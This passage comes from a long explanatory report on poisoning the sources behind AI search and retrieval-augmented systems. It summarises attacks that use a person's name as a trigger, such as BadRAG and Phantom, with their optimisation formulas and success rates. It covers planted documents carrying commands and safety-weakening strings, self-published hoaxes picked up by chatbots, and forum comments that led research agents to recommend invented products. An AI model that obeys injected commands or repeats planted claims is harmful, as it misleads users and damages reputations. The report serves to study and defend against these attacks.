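| Five at random from the top 20 | 1.3 / 1.2 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| Five that differ in content | 1.0 / 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Balanced | 1.2 / 1.0 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Balanced, with the warning | 1.2 / 1.0 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The warning did little on its own, since a model cannot weigh arguments it has not received. Choosing documents that differed in content let in the fewest planted ones, but when the planted texts argued against the proposition, it left answers more slanted than balancing did. Giving the model arguments from the other side as well seems to matter most. When the planted texts argued for the proposition, though, the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

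The full method also worked with four other models, lowering their averages under supportive poisoning from between +0.32 and +0.50 to about +0.05. At the lowest level of poisoning, the improvement for Claude could have been chance (adjusted *p* = 0.18). The classifier added about 1.5% to the time needed to produce an answer. In a store without planted texts, balancing raised the score for coverage of relevant arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with no clear change in accuracy.

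However, the classifier's errors can give the attacker more places. On a question about electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier misclassified them as opposing the machines because of their negative tone, so they filled the two places meant for opposing documents. Four of the five documents then came from the attacker, up from three without the defence. Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately exploits such errors. Such an attacker might also write weak arguments for the other side to displace stronger ones.

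Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, needs no labelled examples. It uses each passage's vector to place it on a line between strong opposition and strong support, then filters out passages that skew the distribution. Wu and Saxena report that it reduced the slant in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6. Both defences can only work with what the retriever finds, so neither can supply a side that is missing from the store.

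### Who can write to the sources behind political answers

Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to publish somewhere that AI search will cite. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, August 2026) measured how hard that would be for political questions. Mochizuki and Noguchi asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search, about the positions of five US and eight Japanese parties on subjects such as economic regulation, and collected 3,861 answers.

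The researchers sorted each cited page by its "content-injection barrier", or how hard it is in practice to publish there. Social platforms and self-run websites have a low barrier. News media and companies have a medium one because they usually have some editorial process, while universities and governments have a high one. They counted the websites of the party in question and of its rivals separately.

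GPT-5 almost never cited low-barrier pages (0.1% of citations at most). It mainly cited the party's own pages, which made up 67% of its citations for US parties and 83% for Japanese ones. Gemini cited low-barrier pages more often, at 13% in the US and 17% in Japan. However, these pages accounted for only about 10% of the text in Gemini's Japanese answers, so they had less influence than their share of citations suggests. Claude cited medium-barrier pages most, at 59% of its US citations. An attacker with only a blog would therefore have had some chance of reaching Gemini's users but almost none of reaching GPT-5's.

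The party in question made a large difference as well. The table shows shares of citations for US parties.

| Model | Republican Party: own pages | Republican Party: news and company sites | Four other parties: own pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 21.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 58.5% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 21.3% |

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to poisoning. The US figures support this only weakly, because they compare one governing party with a group of four that includes the small Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties. A large party attracts more coverage by others whether or not it governs. A low share of citations to a party's own pages also doesn't always mean that an attacker has easy access. GPT-5 cited almost no low-barrier pages, so about two-thirds of its citations on the Republicans must have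 come from government, academic or rival parties' sites, where an outsider cannot easily publish.

Telling the models that the user was conservative, progressive or uninformed about politics hardly changed the kinds of sources they cited. A planted page would presumably have a similar chance of reaching all three groups.

The study measured exposure and did not plant any content. Its questions were also about parties' positions, which the parties' own websites can usually settle. A question such as whether a country should lower its voting age has no equivalent official source, so the models might draw on pages where outsiders can more easily add or change content. Even a party website that no outsider can alter is one-sided. Mochizuki and Noguchi warn that such sources may present only favorable information about themselves, and suggest that the right mix of official and independent sources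 depends on the question.

### Advocacy and poisoning

A campaign group that opposes colonising space might publish seven accurate but one-sided articles on its own website, the same number of documents that Yang and colleagues' attacker added per topic at the highest level of poisoning. The group might also word its headings to match common questions so that AI search finds the articles. Few people would call the group an attacker, but a RAG system that retrieved its articles could give the same slanted answers.

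Neither the intention to persuade nor the effect on the answer can distinguish a poisoning attack from ordinary advocacy. All advocates intend to persuade. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026), a study of texts about COVID-19 treatments, points out that partisan sources can slant a system's output, and this can happen without any attacker. A definition based on slanted content alone would cover most campaign leaflets and newspaper editorials.

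How someone gets the material into the system is a better guide to whether it is an attack. Secretly altering another author's document is clearly an attack, even if every added word is true. So is adding a string that serves only to mislead the retriever. Topic-FlipRAG does both. The Pravda network runs many websites that pose as independent, which is also deceptive because it misrepresents how many people hold a view. The campaign group's signed articles do none of these things. Some cases fall in between and are harder to judge, such as an industry association that pays several experts to write accurate articles without disclosing the payment.

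Concealment matters more in AI search than on an ordinary website. A visitor to the group's site can see who is speaking and take that into account, but a chatbot may repeat the argument without naming the group. In the study of Latvia's election, answers that drew on Russian state media seldom named the outlet. An assistant that names the source of each argument would restore some of this information, whether or not the source is an honest campaigner.

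Balancing does not require the operator to judge motive, since it limits honest campaigners and attackers in the same way. But the operator then has to decide which questions are contested and which positions deserve equal space. Wu and Saxena acknowledge that people disagree about what a balanced answer is. Their examples of possible targets include carbon regulation, which involves a choice between competing priorities, and the safety of the HPV vaccine for adolescents, which extensive clinical evidence supports. If an operator applied the quota of two supporting and two opposing documents to the vaccine, its critics would get as much space as the clinical trials, even if nobody had planted a document.

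## False and slanted answers about a named person

Almost every question about a person contains that person's name, so an attacker has a fixed term to target. An issue such as vegetarianism doesn't offer one. In 2024, two research teams each used detailed knowledge of a retriever to build attacks in which a name in the user's question activates the poisoned text. In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain used a much simpler method, publishing a false claim about himself on his own website. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated it within a day.

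### A name as the trigger

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants to slant the answer to any question that mentions a chosen subject. The mention acts as a trigger, which can be one person's name or a group of related terms. To target the Republican Party, for example, the attacker would gather terms that appear often in news coverage and Wikipedia entries about it, such as "Trump", "Red States" and "Pro-Life".

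A single trigger makes the retriever return poisoned texts for both a request to analyse Donald Trump's immigration policy and a question about his record on trade, while the same questions about Joe Biden return only genuine texts. The attacker needs white-box access to the retriever, but not to the language model, and must be able to add a few texts to the store.

The retrieval condition becomes stricter, because the poisoned text has to score high for every question with the trigger and low for every question without it. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, express this as a quantity for the attacker to minimise:

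*L*(*P*) = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ [ Sim(*f*(*P*), *f*(*Q*ᵢ)) − Sim(*f*(*P*), *f*(*Q*ᵢ ⊕ *t*)) ]

*P* is the poisoned text, *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ are ordinary questions, *t* is the trigger, and ⊕ again means joining end to end. Suppose a draft scores 0.30 for a question without the name and 0.80 once the name is added. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −0.50, and the attacker changes words in the draft to lower the average difference. Chaudhari and colleagues tried just repeating the name, but the retriever never fetched the text. BadRAG uses a different formula that also favors text that scores higher with the trigger than without it.

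A single poisoned text is rarely retrieved for all the terms in a topic. When Xue and colleagues tuned ten texts to a whole group of triggers at once, the retriever fetched one of them for only 29.6% of the triggered questions. Using 200 texts raised this to about 72%. They then wrote a separate text for each term, grouped the texts whose vectors lay close together and merged each group into one. With ten merged texts, the retrieval rate was 98.2%. Those ten made up 0.04% of the store, which implies that it held about 25,000 passages, roughly a hundredth as many as the full Natural Questions collection.

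The attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, a poisoned text ranked first for 98.2% of triggered questions from Natural Questions and 0.21% of questions without the trigger. The rate for triggered questions fell to 61.6% with ANCE and 13.9% with DPR, so an attack on a system using DPR would usually fail at the retrieval stage.

### Unfavourable facts that are true

BadRAG slants answers with a selective-fact attack. The attacker collects genuine articles from broadcasters such as CNN or Fox that portray the target negatively, and builds the poisoned texts from them. Each text also includes a short string of words that gets it retrieved but means nothing to a human reader. The same method works with favourable articles about a politician the attacker supports.

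Xue and colleagues measured how often answers were negative before and after they added ten such texts.

| Questions mentioning | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.46% → 67.2% | 0.22% → 72.0% | 0.03% → 52.5% |
| TikTok | 4.31% → 83.9% | 3.01% → 79.2% | 3.27% → 76.1% |
| "Chinese" | 0.16% → 36.9% | 0.00% → 29.7% | 0.00% → 17.2% |

The answers remained well written. Their average quality score fell only from 7.4 to 7.2, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

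Xue and colleagues suggest that questions about Chinese people were hardest to slant because race has long been debated and is covered extensively in the models' training data, while TikTok is relatively new. Coverage alone doesn't explain the difference well, because few living people have had more written about them than Trump, yet GPT-4's answers about him turned negative almost as often as its answers about TikTok. Developers' efforts to stop models disparaging ethnic groups may explain more of it, as they would protect an individual politician much less.

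When Xue and colleagues replaced the selected articles with passages they had written to be negative, the share of GPT-4's answers about Trump that were negative fell from 72.0% to 4.19%. They conclude that the model detected the written passages as malicious and accepted the articles because they were factual. However, the passages differed from the articles in tone as well as truth. A false article in the measured style of a news report might have worked as well as a true one, and later attacks such as *ToxicRAG* succeeded with calm, detailed falsehoods.

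A negative answer about a politician may be fair. A selective one does harm because a reader who asks for an analysis of a policy receives only the case against it, presented as the whole picture. Yang and colleagues regard this part of BadRAG as the closest forerunner of their work on public issues, which needed no trigger or added string. Selecting true facts about a person also gives the attacker some legal protection, because truth is normally a defence to a defamation claim.

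As a defence, Xue and colleagues propose hiding each word of the user's question in turn and checking how well the rest still matches the fetched text. If hiding a word makes the match much worse, that word may be a trigger. The check separates questions with and without triggers well when the trigger is one word, but not when it is longer, because the operator would have to hide two or more words together and doesn't know how many. It may also be awkward to use for questions about people, because hiding the person's name could make the match much worse even when nobody has planted anything.

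### One document that carries a command

Phantom's attacker adds only one document. Chaudhari and colleagues mainly consider an assistant that reads the files on a user's computer, so the attacker can deliver the document by spam email, a targeted phishing message or a malicious download. The attacker could also put the document on a public website that a RAG system copies.

The attacker's document contains text that gets it retrieved and a command to write negatively about the target. For some models, the attacker adds a string that weakens the effect of safety training. Under the narrower definitions of these terms, this attack is as much prompt injection as poisoning.

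Chaudhari and colleagues tested 25 questions per name, three times each, on a store of more than 8 million passages. The retriever failed to return the document for 4% of the questions about the basketball player LeBron James. The attack on James succeeded between 81.3% and 96.0% of the time across four small open models, and the attacks on Amazon and Xbox succeeded between 80.0% and 89.3% of the time. None of the models gave such answers without the attack. The bare command worked on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, but the attack often needed the extra string to work on Vicuna 7B and Gemma 7B.

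Successful answers in this test opened with a statement of hatred for James. Most readers would take that for a malfunction, so the success rate measures the attacker's control over the model more than damage to James. BadRAG's slanted but fluent answers could more plausibly harm a reputation.

The team also attacked NVIDIA's ChatRTX without using knowledge of its retriever. They added one document to the collection of gaming articles that comes with the program. The document ranked first for a question about Xbox, and the program answered as instructed. The team reported the problem to NVIDIA.

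Both attacks can also make an assistant refuse to discuss the target, which could matter to a small business or an election candidate. BadRAG did this with a text that labelled the retrieved material as private. Claude 3 refused 99.5% of triggered questions drawn from Natural Questions, and GPT-4 refused 74.6%. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's stricter safety training. RAG Security Bench later retested the refusal versions of both attacks.

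These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates may not apply to newer models. They established that an attacker can target a person without predicting what anyone will ask, but not that an outsider could do this to a commercial AI search product, where the attacker can't inspect the retriever and has to compete with the rest of the web.

### The hot-dog champion

Germain's test used commercial products. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Lily Ray, a search engine optimization specialist, had told him companies were changing AI answers just by publishing articles on their own sites. He wrote a page ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists and put himself first. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear.

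According to the page, he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that never took place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the Gemini app and Google Search's AI Overviews repeated the text almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo notes that Claude may have been slower to find the page and not necessarily better at detecting false claims.

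Germain then tried a second hoax, about traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. During the interview with Scientific American, the host searched Google for the subject, and the AI Overview described two of the officers Germain had invented, with their names and cities.

This attacker used one document with no tuned strings and had no access to any component of the systems. Owning a website gave the attacker the write access that laboratory studies usually assume. The page met the retrieval condition because nothing else on the web addressed the question. It met the generation condition because the systems found no evidence against it, and at least some of them did not treat a boastful page on its subject's own website as a weak source.

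The result depends heavily on the subject. Gizmodo points out that Google's data show practically no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page could dominate the topic. Any invented event is a data void, so the test provides little evidence about facts that many pages already state, such as where a well-known politician was born or which company a famous executive runs. Germain told Scientific American that AI tools answer well when many sources agree, and that people should be more careful with product recommendations, recent news and information about local businesses.

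Even famous people can have voids, however. Germain is a BBC reporter with plenty of published work, and the gap concerned one claim about him. An attacker could invent an event in the life of a much better-known person, and at first no page would deny it. A search for that person's name would still return many established sources, and a model might discount a claim about an important event that none of them mentioned. These tests did not include such a claim, so it is unclear how much that would help.

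People with little written about them are more exposed. Suppose a dentist's name appears only on a clinic's staff list and in two online directories. A fourth page accusing the dentist of malpractice could be retrieved for almost any question containing the name, even a patient's neutral question about opening hours. The other three pages would not contradict the accusation. The attacker would not need BadRAG's trigger terms or tuned strings, because the dentist's name would be enough to get the page retrieved.

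Germain's claim was also flattering, trivial and about its own author, so it can't show how a model or a search engine would treat an accusation against someone else. Either might handle an accusation more cautiously, as GPT-4 seems to have done with BadRAG's crudely written passages.

### The first page to fill a void

Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to take the title with an article in which she won a later contest, but when the two claims competed, the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this happened because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking a falsehood can strengthen it in retrieval by adding another page that links the name to the claim. A person who publishes a rebuttal could have the same problem. But this is one journalist's guess about one case, and he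 says there may have been other reasons.

Gizmodo got a different result. When its reporter asked which technology journalists can eat the most hot dogs, Google's AI Overview answered that none were known for it. After further questions, Google's answers mentioned a case of misinformation but didn't name Germain. ChatGPT's answers eventually named him but described the claim as coming from a single misleading or humorous source. Later coverage had evidently corrected the answers in this case, but few victims of a false claim can count on coverage from the BBC and Gizmodo.

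Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs also tested an invented subject. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (2025), he describes inventing a maker of luxury paperweights and spreading three made-up stories about it. Over two months, almost every AI tool he tried used the false information, some less readily than others. He concludes that AI tools favor the most detailed story even when it is false, and advises companies to publish a clear official account of themselves. Ahrefs sells search optimization tools to the people who would act on that advice. Also, a fictitious company has no real customers, press coverage or public records to contradict a false story. Still, the finding about detail fits the laboratory results, in which detailed falsehoods generally did better than bare assertions.

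### Commercial use and Google's rules

Germain chose a silly claim to draw attention to a commercial practice. His investigation found companies influencing AI answers about health and personal finance. In one example from Gizmodo, a cannabis gummy brand got an AI tool to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". When asked about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for retirement accounts holding gold, AI tools gave answers taken from the companies' own press releases. Germain also told Scientific American about a review of a medical product that relied on a fake study the company had put online.

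In follow-up reporting, the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance, as summarised in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). These examples concern products, not people, but they use the same method as the hot-dog page and show that businesses have a motive to keep using it. A firm that can put itself at the top of an invented ranking could presumably put a named competitor at the bottom.

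On 15 May 2026, Google expanded the definition of spam in the opening line of its web search spam policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Search Engine Land, the line had previously defined spam as techniques to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds them with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers.

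Google described the change as a clarification. PPC Land (2026) notes that the update contains no new rules and cites the company's change log, where the stated purpose is to make clear that the policies apply to all of Google Search. Ticong also reports Google's position that it already enforced them. If so, the rules were in force in February, when Germain's page got through, and the new wording alone would not have stopped it.

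The policy may also be a poor fit for a personal smear. Most of the practices it describes are ways to raise a page's rank, such as hidden text, bought links and mass-produced articles. One false article on a personal site involves none of these, although the policy's general wording about deceiving users could cover it. Google penalizes the page after it has appeared, and someone who set up a site for a single accusation loses little when Google removes it. The policy applies only to Google Search, so it does not cover what ChatGPT retrieves by other means.

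The evidence on whether the trick still works is thin. Gizmodo's check showed that the systems had dropped one famous false claim after wide publicity, but not that a new claim would fail. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported on a test with NewsGuard of 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some AI summaries above search results gave more cause for caution. These results may not apply to a new lie about a private person, which does not attract fact-checkers as state propaganda often does. None of these tests repeated Germain's method after Google changed its policy.

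### Deliberate damage to a reputation

A brief search found no confirmed case of someone successfully damaging a named person by planting text for AI search. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because such cases are hard to confirm. The victim would first have to discover what answers a chatbot was giving other people, which many never would, and then trace the answer to a page and show why its author wrote it.

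The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, lists Germain's test under reputational harm and treats the harm as having already occurred. The database labels that assessment AI-generated. The entry is not evidence that anyone's reputation suffered, because Germain wrote the claim about himself and the real journalists in his ranking had given permission.

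A closer match appears in BriefGlance's *AI's Credibility Crisis*, which relays an investigation by a firm called eFAQ into what the firm describes as a coordinated attack on its reputation. Dozens of accounts took part, most of them only days old, and eFAQ says they aimed to influence search results and the summaries that AI assistants write from them. eFAQ is the only source for this, and it is a business rather than a person. The Social Design Agency's leaked proposal to publish invented allegations against Armenia's prime minister did target a person, but it does not show that any chatbot repeated them.

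Defamation suits over errors that nobody planted are a separate category. A language model can make up an accusation without copying it from a page. In a mild example from Gizmodo's check, ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of real journalists, led by Kara Swisher, in place of Germain's claim. Counting such inventions as poisoning would exaggerate how often attackers succeed. The remedies also differ. The victim of a planted falsehood can sue its author, and a website or search engine can remove the page. If the model invented the claim, only the company that runs it can correct the answer.

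Some cases would be hard to place in either category. A former business partner might post lies about someone on a blog, intending them only for human readers, and an AI assistant might then retrieve them. The damage would be the same as in a poisoning attack.

The company behind the assistant may also bear some responsibility. Germain, a journalist, notes that a US law, Section 230, largely shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, but suggests that it may not protect them when an AI tool writes the answer itself. The question is unsettled. If courts agreed with Germain, AI companies would have a stronger reason to check a damaging claim about a private person before repeating it from a single page.

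## Forum comments that make research agents recommend a product

Unlike Germain's hot-dog page, most sellers' pages compete with many others. Many pages already recommend antivirus software or places to eat in Austin, so AI systems may never retrieve a new page praising an invented one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied an attacker who instead adds a sentence to a page that AI systems already read, such as a popular Reddit thread. In their simulations, adding about 13 words to one page got an invented product, service or investment into 22% to 37% of the reports written by three deep-research agents.

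### An attacker with an ordinary forum account

The attacker wants reports on a whole topic to name the chosen product and cite the page that promotes it. Like any user, the attacker can comment on a Reddit thread or edit a Wikipedia article. The attacker can query the agent's search engine but cannot control it, and has no access to the agent's prompts or internal reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues chose these limits because earlier research had assumed that at least one difficult step was already done. Studies of RAG poisoning generally assumed that the attacker could write to the store. GEO studies don't need that access, because anyone can rewrite their own web page, but they largely test pages already in a fixed set of top search results. Getting into those results is hard enough to support a conventional search optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

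An attacker can deal with both problems by adding text to a page that already ranks well. They first find public pages that keep appearing in searches on the topic, then write a short text relevant to the whole topic and post it on one of those pages.

### The same pages for many questions

An outsider cannot predict how a deep-research agent will word its searches, but that matters less if different searches keep leading to the same pages. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

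ρ(*u*) = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ 𝟙[ *u* ∈ *R*(*Q*ᵢ) ]

Here *u* is the page, *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ are *n* questions on one topic, and *R*(*Q*ᵢ) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for *Q*ᵢ. A thread that an agent retrieves for 6 of 10 questions has a recurrence of 0.6. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 phrasings of a question comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner, so the video's recurrence was 1.

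The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, including how to cancel Amazon Prime, which cryptocurrency to buy and where to have brunch in Detroit. A language model reworded each starting question ten times, varying its formality, urgency and geographic detail. The topics came from a list of subjects where people value forum advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the results do not represent web searches in general.

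They ran the questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages were user-generated, and more than half of those came from Reddit. STORM retrieved recurring user-generated pages in all 11 topics, and the other two agents did so in 10.

A page counted as recurring if it appeared for as few as two questions, so these totals don't show how far an attacker could rely on any one page. The number of recurring pages also varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 for cancelling Xfinity internet service but only one for weight-loss supplements, where the researchers suspect that sources such as health authorities dominate the results.

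### One altered page

Zhang and colleagues posted nothing on the live web. Their software, GEOSTORM, intercepted each agent's search results and, if the target page appeared, added the planted text to that page's result. Otherwise it changed nothing, so the attacker could not force retrieval.

For each agent and topic, the simulated attacker targeted the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. Someone targeting a commercial agent would have less information, because they would see only the pages it cited and would have to use ordinary web searches to guess which other pages it retrieved.

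Reddit blocks the simple method these agents use to fetch pages, so they usually see only a search snippet of about 25 words. In the main test, the software added about 13 words to that snippet. The researchers recorded whether the agent received the altered snippet (exposure), whether its report cited the page and whether the report named the invented product.

No report named the product without exposure, so the overall success rate is the product of two probabilities. For Co-STORM:

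P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31

In 100 runs, then, Co-STORM would receive the planted text about 61 times and name the product in about 31 reports.

| Agent | Exposed | Cited the altered page | Named the product | Named it after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

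The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as a citation rate, but in the results that range is the mention rate after exposure. The overall rates may also be somewhat high. Co-STORM's percentages fit 39 mentions in 127 runs, which suggests that the calculation left out some of the 176 questions, perhaps those on topics with no suitable page to alter. The rate would be 22% if the 39 mentions were counted over all 176 questions.

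In one example, a user asked Co-STORM for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. The normal report recommended real restaurants such as Matt's El Rancho and Suerte. After the software added 12 words to the snippet of a Reddit post about food in Austin, the report also described Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, as "highly recommended" and cited the post.

Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, which fits Zhang and colleagues' description of exposure as the bottleneck. Exposure was a smaller obstacle to mentions, because all three agents were more likely to receive the planted text than to name the product once they had it. The agents differed partly because they select material differently. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its working notes, while OmniThink picks the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which filters out some planted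 text.

Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall mention rate to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. When the simulated attacker posted throughout a subreddit (a Reddit topic forum), STORM's rate rose to 51% but OmniThink's fell to 20%, even though OmniThink received planted text in 86% of runs.

### Snippets and whole threads

The main test assumes that the planted words appear in the snippet. On the live web, a search engine shows only part of a thread, which might not include a new comment. Another test avoids this assumption by giving the agents complete Reddit threads from an archive, with about 130 planted words at the end. The attacker altered three pages per topic, and the planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

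Co-STORM named the invented product in 18.8% of reports, STORM in 30.7% and OmniThink in 18.3%. These rates are lower than in the three-page snippet test, but once exposed, the agents still named it 30% to 53% of the time. A comment with many upvotes would appear nearer the top of a thread, where an agent that reads only the beginning is more likely to see it.

The researchers also varied the length of the planted text on the Xfinity topic. With about 8 words in the snippet, exposed agents named the invented cancellation service 15% to 43% of the time. With about 21 words, they named it 50% to 100% of the time. Results for a single topic were not very stable. With about 13 words, Co-STORM's rate after exposure was 72% in this test but 41% on the same topic in the main test.

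### Roadside assistance and cryptocurrency

Agents accepted some invented products much more readily than others. The table shows how often they named each product after exposure to one altered page per topic.

| Invented product or service | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Dating app | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Brunch spot | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
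| Antivirus software | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Product in the vacuum cleaner comparison | 14.3% | 18.2% | No exposure |

The roadside topic had 11 questions and the cryptocurrency topic 22, and agents did not receive the planted text for every question. One or two reports could therefore change a rate considerably, but all three agents named the roadside service more often than the cryptocurrency.

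Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to the motoring organisation AAA, but that a language model may be more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. The form of the question may matter too. Someone looking for roadside help in Minneapolis could use any local company, so another name is a reasonable answer, but a third brand doesn't answer the question of whether to buy a Roomba or a Dyson.

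Even the lower rate could be profitable for a fraudster, who needs only a few victims if each invests a large sum. One Co-STORM report mentioned the invented BananaCoin after Bitcoin, Ethereum and other real currencies, and described it as an appealing option for managing inflation. An investor might find that more convincing than a report that ranked an unknown coin first. But the planted text was attached to someone else's article on the blogging site Medium, where an outsider could add only a response below it.

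The Australian financial regulator ASIC warns on its consumer site, Moneysmart, that investment scammers already create false information designed to appear in AI-generated answers. It does not say how often the answers repeat the false information.

### A fake compound in supplement advice

After news reports of AI-directed spam in supplement forums, Zhang and colleagues ran a further simulation with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts. They chose substances with little or no authoritative evidence of effectiveness, and removed purely factual questions, such as how a substance acts in the body. Most of the remaining questions came from people deciding whether to take a substance. The simulated attacker wanted Co-STORM to suggest a compound that does not exist.

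Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%). It received the text much less often than in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied. When it did receive the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test, so the medical subject does not seem to have made it much more cautious.

The researchers describe these 46 reports as recommendations, but they counted any report that named the compound. In their published example, the report says that some users switched to the fake compound and got better results. This is weaker than direct advice to take it, but it could still persuade someone already considering an unapproved drug.

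### Whether a comment stays up

In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether moderators would leave a planted comment up long enough for it to have an effect, how soon a search engine would index it, or whether the same pages would still rank highly months later.

Reports about Reddit suggest that comments can reach AI answers quickly but may not last. In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), the founder of ReachLLM, a marketing startup, says ChatGPT cited some of its posts within a day, but Reddit has since removed some of them. The startup responds by continuing to post new material. Some of its clients have also created their own subreddits, which they moderate.

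According to The Star, Reddit announced in July 2026 that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year, but that figure doesn't show how many they missed. Volunteer moderators made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025, and short comments give them little evidence to judge by. As Zhang explains in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator cannot easily tell a planted restaurant tip from a genuine one, or ban people from recommending restaurants.

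Wikipedia editors can miss long fake articles as well as short comments. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor of the Chinese edition who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, which went undiscovered for over a decade. Those articles were about obscure subjects, though. An attacker who wants many readers would choose a busier page, where other users are more likely to notice the change.

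A comment that stays up may still not be prominent enough for an AI system to select. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search feature, 10,000 questions three times each. It strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, especially direct replies to the original post. This would disadvantage a new comment from an unknown account, unless the attacker could also arrange upvotes. Formal and directive language was more likely to appear in the answers than personal experience, which may favour comments written like advertisements. The research agents are different systems and may not follow the same selection rules.

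### Forums that changed their rules

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, though members can still discuss both in weekly threads. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators said companies selling these products were using the forum to influence AI search. The moderators also mentioned a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

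Zhang and colleagues say that communities reported attacks and changed their moderation after a draft of the paper became public. However, the r/biohackers moderators cited company spam, not the research, as a reason for their ban.

Reported campaigns are more elaborate than the one-sentence attack in the simulations. A moderator in Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* explains that someone first posts a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation, because strong opinions bring many replies. Brand names then appear in the discussion. The accounts' posting histories make them look like ordinary members, and some accounts belong to real people whom a company has paid.

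One moderator sent 404 Media an example in which a user posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about cholesterol. After others commented, the user added a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the post and deleted it. This is good evidence that moderators face covert marketing, but it does not show how often AI systems repeated that marketing.

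The ban also stops honest members from starting their own threads on two popular subjects. The moderator quoted by Jacobs worries about punishing people who have done nothing wrong.

### Commercial research agents

Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and examined the citations. They did not attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web, which they considered unethical.

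User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). In every topic, Gemini repeatedly cited at least one such page. About a third of its user-generated sources were YouTube pages, where an outsider can comment but cannot change the title or description. Reddit accounted for about 7% of Gemini's citations.

Agents can read pages without citing them, so OpenAI's agent may have read more forum content than the 0.4% suggests. But an attacker with only a Reddit account would probably be much less likely to influence its reports than Gemini's.

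A company can also change its agent's sources at any time. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) cites the tracking firm Promptwatch's finding that Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026. Reddit citations also fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode. Promptwatch did not know the cause and could not rule out a fault in its ChatGPT data collection. If the fall is real, a Reddit comment that manipulated ChatGPT in July might have failed to do so by September, even if neither the comment nor the language model had changed.

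The simulations used GPT-4o-mini, which is far less capable than current commercial models. A newer model might detect that only one comment mentions a restaurant, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Three kinds of defence

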